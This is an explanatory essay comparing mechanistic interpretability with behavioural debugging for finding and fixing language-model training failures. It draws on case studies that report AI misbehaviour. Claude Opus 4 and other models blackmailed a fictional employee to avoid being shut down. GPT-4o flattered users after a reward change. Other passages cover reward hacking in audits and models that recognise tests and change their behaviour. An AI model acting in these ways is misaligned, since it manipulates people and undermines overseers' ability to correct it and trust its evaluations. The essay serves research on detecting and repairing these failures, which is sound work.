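# Interpretability versus behavioural debugging for finding and fixing training failures in language models

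## What it means to debug a trained model, and the tools on each side

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set through a training procedure rather than by hand. The model first learns to predict a large body of text, then usually to imitate example conversations (fine-tuning) and to produce answers that score highly on a reward signal (reinforcement learning). A training failure is an unwanted behaviour that the model acquired from its training data, rewards or training procedure, such as flattering users or cheating on coding tests.

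Developers can try to remove a training failure using evidence from the model's behaviour or from its internal computations. In behavioural debugging, they test the model's outputs, edit its prompts and change its training data without examining those computations. In mechanistic diagnosis, they try to explain the failure from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box, and those that also use activations, gradients or weights are called white-box.

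Researchers disagree about whether interpretability or behavioural debugging works better, partly because they compare tools that do different jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. On that definition, interpretability can be judged against any other method that reaches the same goal.

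### One failure, five stages

In a hypothetical case, a shop fine-tunes a language model on its old customer-service chats, and the new assistant sometimes promises refunds that are against the shop's rules.

The shop detects the problem by running 200 test chats through both the old model and the new one, counting 2 forbidden promises before fine-tuning and 30 after. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) formalise this step in the position paper *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*. They pick a metric $B$, compute the change $B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})$ between successive versions of the model, and call the change a behavioural shift if its size exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a judgement about the application, since a shop might tolerate a few bad promises where a hospital would tolerate no bad advice.

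The next step is to find the trigger. The bad promises cluster in chats where the customer mentions a late parcel. When the shop deletes that mention from one such chat and samples 30 new replies, forbidden promises fall from 22 to 2.

Tracing means finding where in training the behaviour came from. In the shop's case the source is 300 chats from a postal strike, when the shop refunded every late order, so the replies were correct at the time. The model learned the link between lateness and refunds, but not that it applied only because of the strike.

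To repair the assistant, the shop can drop the 300 chats and retrain, add a line about refunds to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), or alter the model's activations while it runs. Whichever it picks, it then has to check that the assistant no longer makes forbidden promises, even when customers describe lateness in new words, and that it still discusses late parcels and grants the refunds the rules allow.

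Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Knowing that lateness triggers the promises does not identify the strike chats as the source, since the model could have learned the link from other text. And the system-prompt line might work even if no one ever finds the source. Both points applied when models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious but it points to a deeper problem in AI training* that a reward signal for good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality, removed the reward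 signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to leave goblins out.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that evaluation records a shift only after it has happened and gives little guidance on preventing the next one. That seems a good reason to explain failures as well as detect them, even if a test suite catches every bad version before release. But it isn't a reason to prefer interpretability in particular, because prompt edits and retraining experiments also explain failures, and they need no access to activations.

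### Tools that work on behaviour and data

An evaluation, such as the 200 test chats, is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can easily rerun it on every saved version of a model, but it only tests the situations its prompts cover. If no test chat mentions a late parcel, the shop won't learn how the model handles one.

Automated auditing agents widen coverage by using one model to test another. Anthropic's release post *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source example. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a scenario and a strategy in plain language. The shop might write "play a customer whose parcel is late and who is losing patience". An auditor model acts out the user, simulates any tools the scenario needs and adapts to the target model's replies. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores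 the transcript on 36 default dimensions, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic reports that current models are not very good at inventing audit strategies from scratch, so Petri works best with specific seeds, and that the judge's scores are more useful for ranking models than as absolute rates.

Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harder problem is evaluation awareness, which the UK government's AI Security Institute describes as models recognising a test and changing their behaviour because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often an audit transcript is judged more realistic than a real one. In audits for reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the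 task), giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised that rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of hacking. This is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits for reward hacking, but it is little evidence about models that hide a flaw on purpose.

Auditing agents mostly help with noticing failures. The standard behavioural tool for finding what triggers a failure is the counterfactual prompt edit, which changes one feature of the prompt and samples again to see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this in a pipeline called CHIVE. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, read a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, whose body multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. In 26 of 30 samples, Gemma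 claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 samples. Names that suggest a range trigger the error, and neutral names such as `multiplier` and `offset` suppress it. A full investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one to two dollars with a strong investigator model. A cheaper model brought the cost of successful investigations below a tenth of that.

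A prompt edit can mislead, because changing a fact in a prompt also changes some of the words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, which looks like gender bias. But when they only paraphrased the questions, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. As a control, they propose paraphrasing a similar share of the tokens and crediting the edited fact only with the effect beyond that. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The control does not erase every effect, since the method still detected gender bias in classifying people's occupations from short biographies, a task where that bias is well documented. A fall from 26 to 1 is a much larger effect than those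 in the medical tests. For the shop, the matching control would replace "nine days late" with "nine days after the date you promised" and confirm that the refund promises continue.

Data ablation applies the same logic to the training set. The shop removes the strike chats, retrains and counts forbidden promises again. It should also retrain without 300 randomly chosen chats, because any change to the data will change a model's behaviour a little. If the promises stop only when the strike chats are removed, the shop has strong evidence that those chats caused them. Each hypothesis requires a training run, which is fine for a small fine-tune but prohibitively expensive for the full training of a large model. The shop also needs to suspect particular data before it can use the method.

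Influence functions can identify training examples that may have caused a behaviour. They estimate how the behaviour would change if one example counted for slightly more or less in training. To do this, they use gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights would change the model's outputs. The shop could rank all its old chats by their estimated influence on the forbidden promises, inspect the highest-ranked ones and ablate what it finds.

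### Tools that read activations, from coarse to fine

The coarsest internal tool reduces a behaviour to one direction in activation space. Collect activations from a set $A$ of chats in which the assistant makes a forbidden promise and from a set $B$ in which it does not, always at the same layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h \in A} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h \in B} h$$

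This is the difference-of-means direction. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. The activations in $A$ are $(5, 7)$ and $(7, 5)$, with mean $(6, 6)$, and those in $B$ are $(2, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$, with mean $(3, 2)$. Then $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation's score is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of $u$. The mean of $A$ scores 8.4 and the mean of $B$ scores 3.4. A new chat with activation $(5, 5)$ scores 7.0, above the halfway point of 5.9, so it lies on the side of the forbidden promises.

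Researchers use this method, or close variants of it, for different properties. Anthropic recorded activations while three open-weight models played 275 characters, including an editor and a ghost, and defined an "assistant axis" as the mean difference in activations between the ordinary assistant and the other characters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) derived directions in *AuditBench* from contrasting prompt pairs, such as those with honest and dishonest responses.

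The result depends on what the two sets have in common. If every chat in $A$ mentions a late parcel and none in $B$ does, $d$ mixes lateness with the promise of a refund, and the calculation alone does not reveal this. A single label can also cover several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

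A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. It computes $w \cdot h + b$ and converts the result into a probability that the property is present, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels. Unlike a difference of means, it can give less weight to a noisy coordinate. A probe detects correlation, though, so one that predicts forbidden promises perfectly might be detecting the word "late". Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

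Steering changes the activation rather than only reading it, by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction during the model's computation. Subtracting $3u$ from $(5, 5)$ gives $(3.2, 2.6)$, whose score is 4.0, well on the side of the permitted replies. If the refund promises then stop, the direction has some causal influence on them. It may also influence other behaviour, so the test has to include chats unrelated to refunds.

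Ciaperoni and colleagues combined a probe with steering on a small model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which had learned to give harmful medical advice through fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad data. Their probe separated the responses of the original and fine-tuned models with over 95% accuracy. They then subtracted the probe's direction at each generated token, $h' = h - \alpha w$ with $\alpha = 15$. In the example they give, this changed the answer from clearly unsafe advice to something more reasonable. The example is a useful demonstration that the two steps work together, but it is thin evidence that the repair works in general, and it doesn't show whether a sentence in the system prompt would have worked as well.

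Directions and probes need somebody to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find properties without labels. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

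ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent (many papers call it a feature), and each column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sparsity penalty, penalises activity among the latents. Suppose the decoder has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and must rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$. It can use the first two at strengths 3 and 4, for a total activity of 7, or the third alone at strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the penalty favours the single latent. The hope is that a latent which wins in this way corresponds to something a person can recognise, and researchers try to name it by reading the texts on which it is most active.

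The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss much of what a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its text prediction fell to the level of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The latents also depend on the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on pretraining data generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs whose training data included chats had them. Newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, use a model trained to describe activations in words instead of a list of latents.

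The finest-grained description is a circuit, a set of internal components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits with activation patching, in which they insert an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If inserting one component's activation from the Italian run into the French run pushes the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. Repeating this across the network picks out a subgraph, and researchers then form and test hypotheses about what each part does. For the shop, a circuit might show some components carrying the mention of lateness forward and others turning it into refund language. A finished circuit should reproduce the full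 network's behaviour, include nothing unnecessary and leave out nothing important. Existing circuits often fall short of this standard, and can describe a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs badly.

### Access without a mechanism

Some white-box tools, such as influence functions and linear probes, use a model's internals without explaining its mechanism. An influence function needs gradients and weights, but it returns a ranking of training examples, which is the sort of evidence a behavioural debugger wants. The ranking doesn't explain how the strike chats changed the computation. A probe needs activations and returns a score. If the shop attaches one to its assistant and blocks every reply that scores above some threshold, it can detect forbidden promises but still doesn't know how the model arrives at them.

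A successful probe shows that activations contain usable information. This supports the case for white-box access, but it is only weak evidence that developers need to understand mechanisms.

### What a fair comparison requires

Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for interpretability tools is a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real, non-cherry-picked tasks. They note that such comparisons are still fairly uncommon. For debugging, this standard amounts to four conditions.

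A fair comparison requires methods that address the same stage of debugging. An SAE latent that helps explain a trigger can't be shown to be better than an influence function that finds a source, because they do different tasks. Two recent experiments each focus on a single stage. Sheshadri and colleagues test noticing with an auditing game, in which an agent must find a flaw that researchers planted in a model. They built 56 of these models, called model organisms, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Karvonen and colleagues test the trigger stage by starting from a behaviour that has already been observed and having a predictor agent estimate whether a given prompt edit would change it.

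A fair comparison also gives each tool the same budget. Sheshadri and colleagues test every tool with the same investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes up to 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. This holds the investigator's effort constant, but the token count excludes the tools' output and the cost of training an SAE, both of which a developer deciding what to buy would have to add.

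The baseline should be the strongest cheap alternative. Uplift, the improvement a tool gives over the same investigator working without it, means little if that investigator had nothing sensible to work with. In AuditBench, the default agent can already set system prompts and hold long conversations with the target. In the CHIVE test, the baseline predictor reads the whole transcript, and the other predictors also get up to five calls to an internal tool. No predictor may run the edit itself, since that would give away the answer, so the test cleanly measures how much the tools' outputs add to the transcript. But a developer faces no such rule, and as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model could just run the edit. At the trigger stage, an internal tool should be compared with an investigation that costs a dollar or two.

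The last condition is a check by intervention or retraining, because plausible explanations of a model are easy to produce and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues base every label on edits they ran. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The shop can test its own findings in the same way. If somebody finds a latent that looks like "refund for lateness", the shop should suppress it, suppress a random latent of similar strength for comparison, and count forbidden promises in both cases. If somebody blames the strike chats, the shop should test that by retraining without them.

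## The case for starting with behaviour and training data

A training failure is an unwanted behaviour, so the only conclusive way to check whether a model still has one is to look at how it behaves. The shop's assistant has the failure as long as it keeps promising forbidden refunds, whatever its activations look like, and needs no further repair once it stops in every kind of chat. People who argue this way can accept that activations carry useful information, but they hold that researchers can trust a reading of activations only after it has predicted outputs, whereas a count of forbidden promises measures the failure directly.

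Most of what developers can change, such as the training data, the rewards and the prompts, also lies outside the network. If the shop found a latent for "refund because of lateness", it would probably still drop the strike chats or rewrite the system prompt, and it could have decided on either by reading the chats. Steering does act inside the network, but developers would have to weigh it against those simpler fixes.

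Experiments on inputs also give causal evidence with little effort. The shop found what triggers the refund promises by deleting one detail from a chat, without any theory of how the network works, and pipelines such as CHIVE automate such edits. The argument is weaker for retraining experiments, which developers of large models can usually run only at a smaller scale.

### The sceptics of mechanistic interpretability

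In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argue that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will not work out. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Compressing a model that much loses the unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.

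Their other argument is interpretability's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to perform one task. Those components accounted less well for the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

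The argument from size counts against explaining a whole model, but debugging rarely requires that. Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` could be explained in one sentence: the parameter names suggested a range. Short behavioural explanations omit unusual cases too, since "lateness triggers refunds" leaves out other triggers. Interpretability's track record seems the better argument, although the record stops in May 2025 and mostly concerns detailed accounts of neurons, latents and circuits.

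Like the behavioural camp, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against focusing on circuits, but they don't recommend relying on behaviour alone either. They favour representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns of activation spread across many neurons. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, comes closer to a purely behavioural view. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the environment in question. This is good advice for debugging when developers can reproduce the environment, but it helps less when they don't know which environment triggers the failure.

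Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, made an earlier version of the case in a series that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). He tells a parable about an image classifier that labels photographs of Black people as gorillas, as a Google product did in 2015. Alice, a researcher, studies the network's neurons and weights and develops a detailed hypothesis supported by five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the network based on her hypothesis, the classifier starts to label many gorillas as people. Bob looks at the training data, sees that it contains few Black people, adds more and retrains the network, which mostly fixes the problem.

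Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable illustrates his view but is not evidence for it. A reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This purely behavioural fix presumably left the classifier's underlying error in place.

The principle behind the parable is more convincing. Casper wants people to judge every method by whether it predicts how a model will handle new inputs, guides a successful edit, or lets engineers replace the model with something simpler. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he wrote that a new Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders, for which he had published ten predictions, was full of interesting insights but fell short of his expectations. Lee et al. (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive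 claims. For failures whose triggers are hard to find during development, however, Casper thought that work on a network's inner mechanisms was the key to progress.

### Early tests of explanation tools

Some of the first direct evidence on whether explanation tools help people find bugs comes from image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested feature attributions, which score each pixel by its relevance to the output and are usually shown as a heat map. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on doctored photographs that put every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and the heat maps highlighted them.

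People made poor use of this information. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Across three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on image backgrounds. The heat maps revealed this reliance, and most participants noticed that they highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions.

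Those experiments used bugs that the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. In one of their set-ups, a network estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and every training image from before puberty carries a hospital's tag. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they measured how often adding it changed the answer. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $x_c$ is the same image with the tag added, and $j$ is the class that had the tag in training, the score is

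$$S = P\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays from outside the class made the network assign 90 of them to the class, the score would be 0.90. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1.

They then gave 200 participants heat maps, a ranking of influential training images, a method that tests for concepts the user names, or no explanation. They also warned a randomly chosen group about possible false signals. Without the warning, none of the methods helped participants detect the fault. Among those warned, only the concept method helped, and only when the signal was visible. In separate measurements, heat maps also tended to make normal networks appear to rely on signals they had not learned.

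This partly supports the behavioural camp, because the researchers established which networks were faulty by editing inputs and counting changed answers, and the explanation tools then failed to recover what that test had shown. But the test worked because the researchers had chosen the tag themselves. The ranking of training images came from influence functions, so the result also counts against part of the behaviour-and-data toolkit. Both studies are good evidence that an explanation can look informative without helping anyone. They are weak evidence about any particular tool in use today, because they used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards and did not test sparse autoencoders or the other methods that researchers now apply to language models.

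### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

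The fuller account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes much of the sycophancy to a change in the rewards. During reinforcement learning, the model learns which answers to prefer from several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

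Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behaviour, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and they were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

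The A/B tests were probably biased in favour of the update. They compared versions partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on a reward made from the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. OpenAI says only that the tests lacked the right signals, but this overlap seems a likely reason.

In this episode, behavioural debugging worked better for detecting and undoing the failure than for explaining it. Testers talking to the model noticed that something was wrong before the launch, and monitoring identified the problem within days. OpenAI could undo the damage before it knew the cause because it still had the old version. It presents its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new reward signal, so the evidence for the cause is weaker than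 a data ablation would provide. OpenAI also does not report using the model's internals.

### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower investigation that included experiments on the cause. The failure was agentic misalignment, in which a model that works autonomously with tools takes harmful actions to reach its goals. In the best-known test, a model with access to a fictional company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter Anthropic post on the same work. Fortune (2025) reported the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Because these rates are similar, a mistake specific to Anthropic's rewards seems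 a less likely cause, though the developers could all have made the same mistake.

Anthropic's researchers began with three hypotheses. Training Claude to be helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other parts of training, such as those for technical skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. The researchers now favour the third hypothesis. At the time, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools.

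In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model, one that had only learned to predict text, on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model not trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

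Researchers ran a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model to check whether it was causing the problem. The rate of misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, which fits a gap in the training better than a reward for bad behaviour. In further runs, models that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better after it. These results are reasonable evidence against a faulty safety reward. The evidence against other parts of training being the cause is weaker, because the reinforcement learning in the further runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness.

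The most obvious repair was to train on scenarios similar to the evaluation. The researchers generated such scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the average rate of misalignment across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The model still behaved well in every example, but it explained its reasons more often. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

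A quite different dataset worked as well with 1/28 of the data. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

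These comparisons are strong evidence about which repairs work, but weaker evidence about why the failure arose, because stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. The prompt edit and the reduced training run test the explanation more directly, but the evidence for a gap still consists of several suggestive results.

The work also shows that passing one behavioural test doesn't mean a failure is gone. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test alone would have missed this difference, but a broader automated assessment, which is also a behavioural tool, revealed it.

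None of these experiments involved reading the model's activations. Kutasov and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability only as one way to fill the remaining gaps in their understanding. For example, they don't fully know why documents teach the constitution better than chats containing the same material, and they acknowledge that this limits their ability to predict how the techniques will work in new settings. They still fixed the failure on their tests. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, though Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had trained on similar scenarios.

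### Failures that nobody thought to test for

The main objection to relying on behaviour is that evaluations find only the problems they test for. OpenAI tested its model extensively and still released a sycophantic one, because none of the tests that counted towards the release decision measured sycophancy. Adding such a test afterwards, as OpenAI promised to do, prevents the same failure from recurring but not failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use will continue to reveal subtler problems.

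Defenders of behavioural testing can answer that the sycophancy was visible in the model's behaviour before launch. Expert testers had noticed something, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than its metrics. It has since promised to let such impressions block a launch, value hands-on testing more, and in some cases add an early test phase with volunteers. These changes would plausibly have stopped the April update, and none requires access to the model's activations.

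It's also unclear that a simple internal tool would have done better. To build a probe for flattery, somebody at OpenAI would first have had to think of flattery, and they could then have written a test for it. This argument doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. Whether they reveal failures that nobody expected is an empirical question, and the results for unwarned participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues are a reason not to assume that they do.

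Automated testing is a more general answer because an auditing agent such as Petri can cover far more situations than a team of testers. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training, and agentic misalignment was one of several problems it found. Anthropic therefore found the failure through broad testing, and also used such testing to measure the repair.

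Even broad behavioural testing can miss failures. Someone has to choose the scenarios and scoring rules, or instruct a model to choose them, and a failure with a rare enough trigger can go undetected in any practical number of conversations. Extra testing is also less useful when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

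## The case for diagnosing failures from a model's internals

Tests show what a model does in the situations someone thought to try. People who favour mechanistic diagnosis argue that developers also need to know why the model behaves as it does, and that they often can't tell from its outputs because different causes can produce the same output. The shop's assistant might promise refunds because it learned to link lateness with refunds, or because it learned to placate angry customers, who mostly write about late parcels. Either habit would produce forbidden promises in the same test chats, but only the habit of placating people would lead the assistant to offer a refund to a customer furious about a scratched kettle. A fix aimed at lateness would miss that habit.

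The shop can test these explanations by editing the prompt so that the customer with the late parcel is calm, then checking whether the promises continue. But somebody has to think of both explanations first, and reading the activations might suggest one that nobody had considered. It might also show that a model behaves well in a test only because it has recognised the test, which can't be learned from its answers in that test, however many are good.

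### Localise, intervene, certify

Some advocates of interpretability think debugging a model should come to resemble debugging safety-critical software. Developers would first identify the components responsible for a fault on a limited set of inputs. They would check this by searching for counterexamples, such as an input that produces the fault while those components are inactive. They would then intervene on the components to remove the fault without changing anything else the model does on those inputs. Finally, they would certify the fix by proving that the fault cannot occur on any input in the set, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample.

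This doesn't require a proof that the model will never do anything harmful. Engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser handles memory safely, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash.

This standard is still very demanding. Suppose the shop wants a guarantee for every 20-word message that a customer could write using a list of 50 words about parcels. There are $50^{20}$ such messages, or about $10^{34}$, which is too many to test one by one, so the shop would have to prove the guarantee from the network's arithmetic. Attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different tokens, is a major obstacle for current verification software. Even a successful proof would not cover messages containing words outside the list. For now, the ideal mostly serves as a reminder that finding a suspicious component is only the start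 of a repair. Anthropic's investigations of its own models have the more modest aim of finding a likely cause and checking it by another method.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool used in several of those investigations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Given the activation at the end of "my parcel is nine days late", the verbaliser might write that a customer is complaining about a delivery and that an apology is likely to follow.

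If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, the reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

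If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The researchers then fine-tune the verbaliser to write these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

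The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes descriptions and receives more reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting into unreadable text. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training and running an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An NLA also reads only one activation at a time, at one layer, and, like a probe, does not explain how the model computed it.

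### Why the descriptions need checking

The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be true, so a false description can earn a high reward if the reconstructor has learned which activation usually goes with it. NLAs do confabulate, meaning that they make verifiably false claims about the text. For a short poem about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

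Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent follow-up, gives the accuracy of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 as only 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

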